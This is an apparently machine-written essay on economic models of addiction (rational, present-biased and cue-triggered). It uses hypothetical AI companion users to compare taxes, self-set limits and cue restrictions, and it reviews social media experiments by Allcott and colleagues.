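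Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that each pack of cigarettes costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, about 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others. They counted only early death, at 6.1 years lost per smoker. Even with mild present bias (a monthly beta of 0.9), they concluded that the tax should be at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational model implies. That figure is for smokers who are aware of their bias and already smoke a little less to restrain their later selves. Naive smokers need a higher tax because they also misjudge how much they will smoke. Since smoking at one age increases smoking at the next, a government that cannot restrict adults enough has a reason to be stricter with the young.

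There is also some direct evidence that such taxes help the people who pay them. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Optimal Taxes for Sin Goods* cites Canadian survey data in which higher local cigarette taxes were associated with greater happiness. If smokers were already choosing well, one would expect the opposite.

Any tax also falls on User A, but a small one does little harm because it removes the minutes A values least. Leaving habit aside, with a charge of 0.25 an hour, A loses 0.03 a night and B gains 0.09. The obstacle to taxing companions is that nobody has an estimate of the harm from an hour of chat comparable to the one for a pack of cigarettes, and for some users the hour could do no harm or even be beneficial.

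Companies could sell limits to aware users who want them, but Gruber and Kőszegi doubt that this works, because one firm can profit by selling a restraint and another by selling a way around it, and because smoking is hard to verify. Limits are easier to sell for phones, since software can measure and block use by itself, and Allcott and colleagues note that blockers for apps and websites already exist. But a user who blocks one companion can still download another, and naive users won't buy a blocker at all. A legal time limit would cover naive users, but it would also bind User A.

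### Whose judgement counts

All these calculations assume that B's morning view of the evening is the correct one. This is open to question, because B is the same person at midnight and may know better then how lonely the night is. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the extra pull of the present as an error. Gruber and Kőszegi argue that people would use the advance view if they voted today on a tax starting tomorrow. Both answers partly assume that the advance view is correct, which is what they need to show.

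Gruber and Kőszegi's better reply is that a small tax helps B at every moment, including midnight. B's last minute of chat was barely worth having even at the time, so B loses almost nothing by giving it up and gains from every later night that the tax shortens. This argument justifies only a small tax and leaves open whether B should have to stop after an hour.

Rasmusen (2012) argues in *Internalities and Paternalism* that if policymakers treat a person's present and future selves as separate people and add up their gains and losses, they can justify banning a vice even for someone with no present bias, provided that person cannot borrow freely. That approach would justify interfering with User A. Judging people by their own earlier plans avoids this problem, because A's behaviour matches A's plan.

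Another objection is that people may accept a commitment device out of confusion or to please the experimenter, so take-up may not be good evidence of present bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, which makes little sense for someone trying to exercise more. Take-up had little to do with measured present bias, and making people more aware of their bias reduced take-up.

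Allcott and colleagues answer that the gym contracts were a single decision about something unfamiliar, whereas their participants set limits on their phones and kept those limits for 12 weeks. The people who used the limits also tended to show other signs of wanting to restrain themselves. This is a good reply for phones, but it covers only people willing to join a long study in which the researchers encouraged them to set limits.

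The beta–delta formula is not the only one that can explain a genuine wish for a limit. In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, people count later harm in full, but temptation adds a fixed amount to the value of use in the moment. If temptation made each hour seem worth 0.5 more to B at night, B would again plan one hour and stay for 1.5. The two models predict different responses to warnings. Convincing B that each hour does 0.2 more harm would shorten B's use by six minutes if B is present-biased, and by twelve if B is tempted.

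## The cue-triggered model: use set off by prompts and moods

User B stays half an hour too long every night. Many people are less regular and leave an app alone for days, then spend half a night on it after a bad phone call or a message from the character. Cue-triggered models explain this uneven pattern by treating such events as cues. A cue sets off the urge to use the app because the person has often used it when that cue was present.

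### Laibson's theory: habits tied to a setting

Laibson's *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001) builds on psychological experiments in which a cue and a good repeatedly appear together. After enough pairings, the person values an extra unit of the good more when the cue is present. In Laibson's model, each cue in effect has its own habit stock, which matters only while that cue is present, whereas the habit stock in Becker and Murphy's model raises desire every evening, wherever the person is.

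The first moments of chat were worth 1.25 to User A, plus 0.75 from habit. Suppose the habit is tied to A's bedroom, where A always chats, and adds nothing elsewhere. If the later harm stays at 0.5 an hour, A will chat for 1.5 hours in the bedroom but only 45 minutes in a hotel.

The cue changes what A wants, but A chooses well on both evenings because Laibson keeps the rest of the rational model. The theory can still explain why a sensible person avoids temptation, since meeting the cue creates an appetite they must give something up to satisfy. It also implies that companies have a reason to attach cues to their products.

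Soldiers who took up drugs in Vietnam often stopped after returning home. Becker and Murphy attribute this to the end of wartime stress, but the link between habit and setting also helps explain it. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, note that addicted veterans relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the period, and suggest that this was because they met fewer familiar triggers in the United States.

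Bernheim and Rangel doubt that a cue only changes tastes. If a craving made the drug more valuable, an addict checking into a clinic should prefer one that supplied the drug on request. But many addicts enter a clinic because they expect cravings and want to be unable to act on them. A theory in which people restrict their own choices to avoid cravings does not explain this behavior.

### Bernheim and Rangel's sequence

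In Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), cues affect a person's decisions without changing their tastes. In cold mode, the person considers every option and all its later effects, but a cue can trigger a hot mode in which they use the substance regardless of the consequences.

The person starts each period in cold mode, at a level of addiction that reflects past use, and chooses their surroundings. They can go where the substance and its cues are common, such as a party, or spend a duller evening at home. They can also enter rehabilitation, which is the least pleasant option but rules out use for that period.

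The cues they meet are then random. The probability that a cue triggers hot mode is zero for someone who has never used the substance. It rises with the level of addiction and is higher at the party than at home. A person in hot mode always uses, while a person who stays in cold mode decides whether to. Using usually raises their addiction by one level for the next period, and abstaining lowers it by one, but never to the level of someone who has never used.

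For a companion user, the first choice might be whether to leave the phone by the bed or in the kitchen. The user always makes this choice deliberately, even on evenings when they later use the companion without deliberating.

In words, the value of a plan is:

u + q × b + d × [(1 − q) × value one level down + q × value one level up]

Here u is how good the period is without use, b is the extra pleasure from using, and d is the discount for one period's delay. The chance that the person ends up using, q, is 1 if they plan to use and 0 if they are in rehabilitation. If they plan to abstain, q is the chance that they enter hot mode in the surroundings they chose, so a sincere plan to abstain can still fail.

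The person picks the plan with the highest value. They use on purpose when b is larger than the discounted gap in value between being one level down and one level up. Early on, when another step does little damage, that gap is small and they use freely. As the damage grows, they may try to abstain while still going to parties, then start avoiding the parties, and finally enter rehabilitation. If the damage levels off among the most addicted, the gap shrinks again and they stop trying to abstain. Binges can occur at any stage after the first use, because an evening in hot mode raises the level of addiction and makes another more likely.

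People in this model know their own weakness. They can relapse repeatedly without the naivety that O'Donoghue and Rabin thought severe addiction usually requires.

### Why hot-mode use counts as a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, compare hot-mode use to the mistake American visitors make in London when they look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. The mistake does not show a preference for danger, because the visitors want to cross safely and would be grateful to anyone who held them back.

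The corresponding error with drugs is a bad forecast of pleasure. According to Bernheim and Rangel, the brain has a fast system that learns how much pleasure to expect in a given situation, and slower reasoning that can overrule it. The fast system's forecasts are roughly accurate for ordinary goods. But addictive drugs act directly on that system, regardless of how much pleasure they give, so familiar cues come to trigger a forecast of far more pleasure than the drug delivers, and the person acts on that forecast.

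Hot mode does not change how good the drug is for the person, so their cold-mode preferences remain the right standard for judging what they did in hot mode. The present-bias model offers no such clear standard. Some addicts also say they are making a mistake while they are making it. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of one who rushed out to find heroin, knowing that it would be disastrous. In the present-bias model, someone with a beta of 0.5 would think the choice correct at the time.

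Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that officials could abuse this argument. If some choices do not reveal what people want, a government could call almost any way of life a mistake. They point out that clinicians once classified homosexuality as a disorder because it departed from a norm, without hard evidence of any fault in decision-making. They therefore ask for objective evidence of such a fault before anyone overrules a choice. Disapproval of people who spend their evenings with an AI companion would not meet that standard.

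### Wanting without liking

The evidence for such a fault in drug use comes largely from research on wanting and liking, especially by the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. In experiments that Bernheim and Rangel summarise, animals, often monkeys, saw a cue and received a reward a few seconds later. At first their dopamine system responded to the reward. After repeated trials it responded to the cue, in proportion to the size of the expected reward, and no longer reacted when the reward arrived. The system therefore seems to predict rewards rather than produce the enjoyment of them.

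Other experimenters used rats' facial expressions to measure how much the rats liked sweet or sour tastes. Neither stimulating nor suppressing the dopamine system changed the expressions. Small injections of amphetamine into one part of that system made rats want a reward more without liking it more. In human studies, blocking dopamine with another drug did not reduce the pleasure that users reported from amphetamine or nicotine.

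Wanting can therefore grow while liking stays the same or even falls, as liking does when a regular user develops tolerance. In terms closer to economics, Berridge and Aldridge argue that cue-triggered craving can depend on a change in decision utility, the value that drives a choice, rather than in experienced utility, the value of the experience itself. Economists usually assume that the two match, which is why they infer what people like from what people choose.

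### User C

User C gets the same benefit from an AI companion as A and B, so after x hours another hour is worth 2 − x. Each hour causes C 1.0 of later harm, the same as for B. On three evenings in four, nothing triggers hot mode, and C stops after one hour, the amount C thinks best. On the fourth evening, a cue triggers hot mode and C stays for three hours. C averages 1.5 hours a night, the same as A and B.

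C gains 0.5 from a calm evening. On a hot evening, the three hours bring 1.5 of benefit and 3.0 of harm, a net loss of 1.5. One hot evening cancels the gains from three calm ones, so on average C gains nothing from the companion. C would gain 0.5 a night by always stopping after an hour, so the loss from hot evenings averages 0.5 a night, four times B's loss. In this example, the later harm grows in proportion to the hours. If a third late hour did more damage than the first, C would do even worse.

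After two hours, C still wants to keep chatting but gets no pleasure from another minute, even before counting the later harm. User B never keeps chatting past the point of enjoyment, because present bias makes B neglect later harm but not misjudge tonight's enjoyment.

This example fixes the chance at one in four to keep the arithmetic simple. In Bernheim and Rangel's full model, it would rise with C's past use and fall if C chose surroundings with fewer cues. If leaving the phone in the kitchen halved the chance to one in eight, C would gain 0.25 a night, and would leave it there as long as the inconvenience was a smaller loss than that.

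### What could act as a cue in a companion

A notification is the obvious candidate for a cue. It might show only that a message is waiting, or it might quote the character saying "I miss you". A plea to stay when the user says goodnight could work the same way. So could a preview of the character's reply, much as a small taste of a drug can set off a relapse. Places and times can also become cues without any action by the company. Someone who always chats in bed may feel the urge to chat when they lie down.

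Moods are harder to control than notifications. Stress can set off relapse among drug users, and loneliness late at night could set off a chat for a person who has often relieved it that way, even with notifications turned off.

Companions also differ from most drugs because their makers can supply the cues. A heroin user may pass a familiar corner by accident, and Bernheim and Rangel treat cues as random events that people influence only through their surroundings. A companion's maker can choose when to send a message and what it says, and could learn from past sessions when a particular user is most likely to reply. C's chance of a hot evening would then depend partly on how the maker designed the companion.

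### Limiting cues, helping people commit, and taxes

Bernheim and Rangel favour policies that prevent mistakes while leaving deliberate users free, such as limits on cues. Restrictions on tobacco advertising remove some triggers with little harm to people who have decided to smoke. For C, halving the number of hot evenings is worth 0.25 a night and leaves calm evenings unchanged. Limits on companions' messages would be a greater loss to users, because some people enjoy an affectionate message and may regard it as part of the relationship they signed up for. If unprompted messages were off until the user asked for them, these people could still receive them.

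Fewer cues can also lead to more use. In the 2002 version of the model, a lower risk of hot mode reduces unintended use but encourages newcomers to use on purpose, because starting is less risky. A regulator who counted only total hours might think a policy that reduced cues had failed, even though people chose the additional hours.

The second approach is to help people commit in advance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest filling prescriptions for an addictive substance the day after the order, so that only people who planned ahead can get it. A companion could apply the same rule to time, allowing more than an hour only to users who asked the day before. User A could request 1.5 hours every day. User C would choose one hour and keep to it on hot evenings too, for a gain of 0.5 a night. An override available the same evening would undo this, because C would use it in hot mode.

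Bernheim and Rangel recommend counter-cues, such as the pictures of diseased lungs that Brazil and Canada require on cigarette packs. A vivid picture may make a smoker stop and think when the same information in plain text does not. They expect education to work best before first use, because knowing that a forecast is faulty does not correct it.

Taxes do worse. A charge of 0.25 an hour would not shorten C's hot evenings at all, but it would cut the calm ones from an hour to 45 minutes, even though C was already choosing well on those evenings. Even with the money fully refunded, C would lose about 0.02 a night, whereas B would gain 0.09 from the same charge. Hot evenings are already the worst for C, and C would pay four times as much tax on them as on calm ones.

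Bernheim and Rangel compare taxing hot-mode use to taxing people for bad luck, and conclude that a subsidy could be better. In their 2005 simulations, which leave out harm to others, the best policy was a subsidy of 11% of the price for a drug resembling heroin and 17% for one resembling cigarettes. These figures deserve little weight, because the cigarette figure rose to 91% when they also allowed a subsidy for rehabilitation, and they had not worked out why. The simulated smokers also barely reacted to prices, which Bernheim and Rangel call probably unrealistic, and a tax can do little good if it doesn't change how much people smoke. The conclusion that taxes do little to reduce hot-mode use is more secure, because it follows from the definition of hot mode.

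### Whether anyone can observe the cue

The model can seem to explain anything, because one can assume there was a cue whenever C stays for three hours and no cue whenever C leaves after one. It can be tested only if someone can identify the cue without looking at how long C stayed.

Pennesi (2020), in *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior*, shows how to make such models testable. The researcher measures the strength of the cue separately, for example by the loudness of a sound or the size of a picture. The value of each option is then a weighted average:

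value = (1 − w) × value in the cold state + w × value in the hot state

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the cue gets stronger, so strengthening the cue can reverse a person's choice between any two options at most once. The model would be wrong if, for example, a small picture left someone with their usual drink, a larger one switched them to a new drink, and a still larger one switched them back.

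Notifications are easy to test as cues because a company knows when it sent each one and could send them at random to see whether people then use the companion for longer. Such a test could show that notifications cause extra use, but not that the extra use is a mistake, since Laibson's theory also predicts longer use after a cue without treating it as a mistake.

Loneliness is a more serious difficulty, because it has no physical scale and may make chatting more valuable. Suppose that on C's lonely evenings the first moments of chat were worth 4 instead of 2. With later harm of 1.0 an hour, three hours would then be the right length, and C would have made no mistake. To tell a mistake from a real increase in value, researchers would need to know how C felt during the third hour, or what C had wanted for lonely evenings when deciding calmly in advance.

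Bernheim and Rangel propose comparing intentions with later behaviour. In 2000, 70% of US smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Failure within a week of a firm decision to quit is some evidence of how often people enter hot mode, but it is weak on its own because naive present-biased people also break such resolutions.

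Cues also cannot explain every short-sighted choice. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) gives the example of people who would take $50 now over $100 in three years, but would not take $50 in six years over $100 in nine. It argues that the immediate money probably did not arouse them emotionally, since the pattern persists when both payments are delayed by a month. Some companion users probably stay too long on calm evenings, as B does.

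The original model also does not explain well why some people stop for good, because nobody in it ever quits completely as long as some chance of hot mode remains. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* describes recovery without treatment as widespread and adds a process that strengthens self-control and makes use less rewarding as people age. This addition makes the model more realistic but also gives it another way to fit whatever people do.

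### From drugs to conversation

The argument that hot-mode use is a mistake depends on drugs acting directly on the brain's forecasting system, and a conversation puts no chemical into the brain. The 2002 paper says that the probability of hot mode may reasonably be zero for substances that affect wanting less strongly than drugs do, in which case the model becomes an ordinary rational one. If the same is true of companions, the cue-triggered model reduces to the rational addiction model.

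Allcott and colleagues cite Bernheim and Rangel among the sources for their definition of digital addiction. But that definition does not require the brain's forecasts to be wrong, so evidence that phone use meets the definition does not show that phones distort those forecasts.

Some of the evidence shows that cues can change behaviour without any drug. The monkeys learned to respond to cues for ordinary rewards, and hungry shoppers buy more food even though they know the hunger will pass. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one sweet at once or two if they waited, and covering the sweet helped them wait. With ordinary rewards, however, the forecast pleasure usually matches the actual pleasure, so a strong urge to open a companion app could accurately reflect how much the user will enjoy it.

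A mode in which people chat regardless of the consequences is therefore probably too extreme to describe most companion users. Pennesi's weights allow a milder effect, in which a message at midnight makes users more likely to keep chatting but they can still stop. Whether the extra time is a mistake would depend on whether users had come to want the chats more than they liked them. Trials of daily chat have begun to measure this.

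## How the three models can be told apart

Users A, B and C each average 1.5 hours a night with an AI companion, so a company that recorded only average hours could not tell them apart. But judged by what each would choose calmly in advance, A loses nothing, B loses 0.125 a night and C loses 0.5. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that usage data alone can show how often people make mistakes, because someone can always insist that people prefer whatever they choose. Researchers also need to know what people planned, what they expected and how they respond when something changes.

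### The same hours, three different losses

For simplicity, suppose there is no habit, so one evening has no effect on the next. An evening of x hours is then worth:

2x − x²/2 − h × x

The first two terms are the total benefit of the chat. The later harm from each hour, h, is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B and C.

A stays for 1.5 hours, which is worth 3 − 1.125 − 0.75 = 1.125, the most A can get. By the same formula, B's evening is worth 0.375, less than the 0.5 B would have got from the single hour B planned. C has three calm evenings worth 0.5 each and one hot evening worth −1.5, so the average is zero. C would average 0.5 by always stopping after an hour.

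### What four measures would do

The table gives average hours a night under each measure, with the nightly loss in brackets. Users get the fee back as a lump sum, and nobody can override a limit on the same evening.

| Measure | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 (0) | 1.5 (0.125) | 1.5 (0.5) |
| Fee of 0.5 an hour | 1.0 (0.125) | 1.0 (0) | 1.125 (0.59) |
| Optional one-hour limit | 1.5 (0) | 1.0 (0) if aware | 1.0 (0) if aware |
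| Compulsory one-hour cap | 1.0 (0.125) | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (0) |
| Half as many triggered evenings | 1.5 (0) | 1.5 (0.125) | 1.25 (0.25) |

The fee reduces all three users' hours, but this doesn't show whether they are better off. It harms A, solves B's problem, and harms C because it reduces C's use only on calm evenings.

So people can respond strongly to price even when cues trigger a lot of their use. In Bernheim and Rangel's simulation of a drug resembling heroin, the weekly chance of unwanted use reaches as high as 80%, yet a 1% price rise cuts total consumption by 0.97%. To detect a user like C, a researcher would have to check whether the longest sessions get shorter.

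The result for B assumes that B feels the fee at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead treat a price as a future cost, because money spent today cannot be spent on other things later. In that case B halves the fee as well as the harm, stays for 1.25 hours, and would need a fee of 1.0 to stop on time. This suggests another test, which is to compare responses to credit that runs down on the screen and to a bill at the end of the month. A would respond about equally to both, but B would respond more to the credit.

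### A checklist for reading the evidence

| Evidence | Rational (A) | Present-biased (B) | Cue-triggered (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use falls before an announced charge | Yes | Yes, but less | On calm evenings |
| Wants a limit | No | If aware | If aware |
| Uses more than they wanted in advance | No | A little, on most evenings | A lot, on some evenings |
| Long sessions follow cues | Only if the cue makes chat more valuable | Only if the cue makes chat more valuable | Yes |
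| Wanting rises as liking falls | Possible | Possible | Yes, even past the point of enjoyment |
| Use stays lower after a pause | Yes, if there is habit | Yes, if there is habit | Yes, if there is habit |

Allcott and colleagues combine several of these tests in one model, which treats the rational user as a special case who feels no temptation and takes full account of habit. They use paid pauses and self-set limits. They also estimate how far people take habit into account from the fall in use before an announced payment, and how much temptation people fail to foresee from their errors in predicting their own use.

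#### Announced changes

Under both the rational addiction and present bias models, users cut down before an announced charge, so a fall in use alone cannot show which model is right. A weak response is also ambiguous, because it could come from present bias or from projection bias, the tendency to choose as if one's present tastes will last. People with projection bias may correctly predict that using a companion less this month would make them want it less next month, and still not cut down to prepare for a charge.

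Gruber and Köszegi propose a sharper test that compares how people respond to charges with different lengths of notice. The researcher assumes that people are consistent over time and estimates their patience from their responses to a charge today and a charge one period away. If people are present-biased, the estimate will understate their patience, and they will respond more than it predicts to a charge two periods away. Gruber and Köszegi's smoking data were too imprecise for this test, but a company with daily records of many users might be able to run it.

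The test works better for hours of use than for decisions to delete an app. Gruber and Köszegi point out that in O'Donoghue and Rabin's all-or-nothing model, nobody quits ahead of an announced price rise, because waiting until the price goes up doesn't make quitting any harder.

#### Demand for limits

Both B and C may want a limit, so demand for one is evidence against A but does not separate the other two. Also offering a bonus would help separate them. Suppose users earn 0.1, felt immediately, for each hour they stay below three hours a night. If their behaviour did not change, each would earn 0.15 a night on average. A and C would value the offer at only slightly more, about 0.155. An aware B would value it at about 0.205, because it would also shorten evenings that B thinks are too long. But C would give up to 0.5 a night for a firm one-hour limit, four times as much as B would, because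 a limit still works in hot mode, unlike a small bonus.

Carrera and colleagues used this kind of valuation in their gym experiment. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8, and a higher valuation suggests that they want the incentive to make them go more often. On average, participants valued getting themselves to go at $1.78 to $3.00 per additional visit. When the researchers made people more aware of how much they overestimated their attendance, this measure rose, as a measure of awareness should, but demand for commitment contracts fell.

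Refusing a limit does not prove that someone resembles A either. Suppose that on occasional terrible evenings, the first moments of chat are worth 4 to B instead of 2. B would then want three hours and stay for 3.5, and a one-hour limit would leave B 1.875 worse off. On every other evening, the limit leaves B 0.125 better off. An aware B should turn it down if terrible evenings come more often than one in 16.

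#### Plans, expectations and behaviour

Surveys often ask how long people expect to use a product. Carrera and colleagues distinguish how people want to behave, how they expect to and how they actually do. For A, all three match. An aware B wants an hour, expects 1.5 and stays for 1.5, so an accurate forecast does not show that B is content. A naive B wants and expects an hour but stays longer. People who are partly aware expect something in between, as the gym members did. Their average beta was 0.55, but they behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84.

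An aware C would correctly predict an average of 1.5 hours an evening but never spend 1.5 hours on any evening. C's monthly figures would look just like an aware B's, so researchers need to compare plans with behaviour evening by evening.

The checklist can rule out a self-control problem, but it can't detect someone who is wrong about the harm, such as an A who underestimates it, keeps to the plan and refuses limits. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that someone with such a false belief, unlike a present-biased person, makes the same misjudgement in advance as in the moment.

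#### Pleasure, and use after a pause

In the rational model, tolerance and reinforcement can make a user want a companion more even as it satisfies them less, so this pattern does not prove the cue-triggered model. Questions about the last few minutes of a session are more informative than questions about overall enjoyment, because only the cue-triggered user keeps chatting past the point of enjoyment.

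Lower use of a companion after a paid pause has ended is evidence of habit, which all three models allow. Gruber and Köszegi show that, with the same underlying tastes, past use raises current use most in naive people and least in people without present bias. But tastes differ, so researchers cannot identify a user's type from the strength of the habit. A lasting effect also doesn't mean that a habit is harmful. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) found that households in their soap-dispenser experiment were still washing their hands more often long after monitoring and incentives had ended.

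### When one group contains all three users

Suppose researchers offer an optional one-hour limit to a group that is half A's and half aware C's. Half accept it, and average use falls from 1.5 hours to 1.25. A group of only B's, half aware and half naive, would produce the same figures.

The right policy differs between the two groups. Among the A's and C's, the optional limit has already helped everyone who needed it, so making it compulsory would only hurt the A's. Among the B's, a compulsory limit would help the half who still lose 0.125 a night. The average gain from the optional limit is 0.25 a night in the mixed group and 0.0625 among the B's. Records from before the offer could also distinguish the groups, because only the C's have three-hour evenings.

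Real groups of users are probably mixed. Bernheim and Rangel report that even with cocaine, only 15% to 16% of people become addicted within ten years of first use. For social media, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of their participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. These estimates are good evidence that people overuse by different amounts, but not that they do so for different reasons. The model behind the estimates assumes steady temptation and has no cues, so C would probably appear in it as someone under strong temptation every day.

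The best fee is also different in a mixed group. With equal numbers of A, B and C, the fee of 0.5 that cures B does slightly more harm than good overall. The best fee would be about 0.18, because a small fee does A and C very little harm and does B the most good per unit charged. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that if a government shares the revenue from such a tax equally, people with good self-control can end up better off, because they usually consume less and so pay less tax. A would hardly benefit, because A uses the companion about as much as the others do.

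The same person can also fit different models at different times. Someone might choose a long chat on a free Saturday, stay half an hour too long on a work night, and chat for half the night without meaning to after a bad phone call. In Bernheim and Rangel's simulation of a drug resembling cigarettes, the typical user smokes on purpose for nearly 20 years, then alternates between deliberate smoking and attempts to abstain. A questionnaire that assigns each person to one model would miss such changes, so it makes more sense to classify each evening separately.

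One way around the problem is to let users sort themselves in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest taxing an unhealthy product heavily and selling a one-cent licence that exempts the buyer from future tax. A rule that companion users must ask a day ahead if they want more than an hour would sort them in the same way. It works even on a naive B, who would decline an optional limit as unnecessary but would also see no reason to request a second hour.

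It works less well if people ask for a whole week at a time. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that projection bias can distort such choices. For example, a person who feels lonely on Sunday might request three hours for every night until Saturday.

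## Experiments that pay people to stop using social media and ChatGPT

Economists have tried many of these tests on social media, but nobody seems to have tried them on AI companions. The best model for a study of AI companions is a 2020 field experiment in which Allcott and colleagues paid some Americans to use social media less and let others set limits for themselves. A 2026 experiment paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, but most of them used it mainly for work, and the experiment didn't offer them a way to limit their own use.

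### How the social media experiment worked

Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts did not mention phone use, to avoid attracting people already worried about it. The 1,933 people in the final analysis each installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers counted web browsers as social media, along with Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

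The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants to receive a temporary payment for cutting down, and independently chose 60% of all participants to receive a tool for setting daily limits. Some people got both and some got neither, so the researchers could measure each effect separately.

The experiment paid people $50 for each hour that their average daily use fell below a benchmark close to their earlier use, up to $150. Over the 20 days counted, this was $2.50 per hour avoided. People learned three weeks in advance whether they would be offered the payment, so the experiment could also test whether they prepared for it.

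### Use after the payments ended

While the payments lasted, people who received them used social media 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. They evidently valued much of their time on these apps at less than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

This is good evidence of habit formation, because the only lasting difference between the groups was that one had recently used social media less. In the researchers' model, an extra minute a day for three weeks raises use by 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks and by 0.10 over the three weeks after that. User A's habit rule works the same way, but from one night to the next.

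The result doesn't show what the habit consists of. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may learn and then forget how to get the most from an app, that online friendships may fade without attention, or that cues may trigger use automatically. The friendship explanation would not apply directly to companions, since the user isn't talking to a human friend. But a companion that remembers months of conversation could have a similar effect, because its value to the user grows as they talk to it.

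### Three weeks' notice

The rational addiction model predicts that use falls before the payments begin. According to Allcott and colleagues, someone who took full account of habit would have spent 16 fewer minutes a day on social media during the notice period.

Social media use actually fell by about 5 minutes a day, mostly in the first half of the period. People who were preparing for the payments should have cut down more as the payments drew nearer. The payment group had also used social media slightly less than the control group just before the announcement, so part of the early fall may have been chance. The researchers therefore relied on the second half, when the fall was only 2 minutes a day, which is 12% of the rational response and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

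Participants understood that their use was habit-forming. They predicted that the payment would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and that some of the reduction would last after the money stopped. But they hardly acted on this knowledge, as projection bias predicts.

Present bias is a less likely explanation. It would weaken the response roughly in proportion to beta, so beta would have to be near 0.12, far below the average of 0.55 that Carrera and colleagues estimated for gym members.

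The weak response counts against full rationality, but less strongly than the 12% figure suggests. The researchers' estimate of how use responds to price implies that a typical participant gave up less than $2 over the three weeks by not preparing. Some may have noticed the opportunity and decided it wasn't worth the effort. A heavy companion user whose habit is damaging a marriage could have more at stake and might plan ahead more carefully.

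### Limits that people set for themselves

The limit tool let people set a daily time limit for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. In surveys, the researchers asked people how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set matching limits, but did not pay them to do so.

About 89% of people who had access to the tool set at least one limit lower than their use on some earlier days. In the final three weeks, after the last survey, 78% still had such a limit. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool cut social media use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

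The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day, instead of 22, if people had always obeyed them. The reduction was smaller mostly because people asked for more time after reaching a limit. Roughly half of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, where people had been less likely to set limits. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps. A study of companion users that recorded only one app could therefore overstate the effect of a limit.

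The researchers also measured how much participants valued the tool by offering them a series of choices between keeping it for three more weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. They carried out one of the choices for a few randomly selected participants. On average, participants would turn down $4.20 to keep the tool. About 58% would turn down some money, and 20% would turn down more than $10.

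This is the experiment's strongest evidence against the rational model, in which nobody would pay for such a limit. Encouragement from the surveys probably raised take-up, but it less easily explains why people turned down money three weeks later. When Allcott and colleagues used the valuation method from Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment, they estimated even larger self-control problems. About a quarter of participants said they wanted the payment partly to restrain themselves, even if it might earn them less than a fixed sum.

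Participants were not fully aware of the problem. Even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use, people in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. The researchers calculate that people underestimated their temptation by a quarter. The average participant was therefore closer to an aware B than to a naive one.

Yet only 5% of the original sample already used an app to limit their phone use. Allcott and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that existing tools are too easy to evade, that people don't know about them, or that the wasted time isn't worth much. The last explanation is plausible for many participants, since $4.20 over three weeks is only 20 cents a day.

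### How the researchers reach 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, almost twice the reduction they observed among people who had the limit tool.

The first step is to measure how strongly use responds to price. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so cutting it by a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour.

In the first three weeks, the limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the tool removed all temptation, then temptation had been increasing use by as much as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour would (24.3/60 × 2.68 = 1.09), and a charge of $1.09 an hour would bring use down to what people would choose in advance.

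Habit then enlarges the effect. Adding up the later effects of one minute of use (0.34 + 0.10 + smaller amounts) gives about 0.49. If people permanently cut 24.3 minutes of tempted use, the weaker habit would remove roughly another 12 minutes, which would remove another 6, and so on. In total:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the 153 minutes that participants spent on social media at the start.

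The last step is the least certain, because if habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers suggest that people became less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. Nobody has observed the full 48-minute reduction, so the 16% figure is much more certain.

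The 31% estimate may also be too low. People could often override their limits, so the tool probably left some temptation in place, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations give higher figures. But the experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the participants were not a representative sample. Self-control problems fairly clearly cause a substantial minority of use, but the exact share is uncertain.

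Estimated overuse also varies widely around the average, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over an hour for about a third. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that tools letting each person choose how much help they need may therefore suit people better than uniform rules.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the researchers inferred differences between people from how strict their chosen limits were. Some of the 22% may be content with their use, like User A, while others may be naive and see no need for a limit.

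Overuse also does not mean that people would be better off without social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Similarly, User B's overuse of the companion does not mean that User B would be better off without it.

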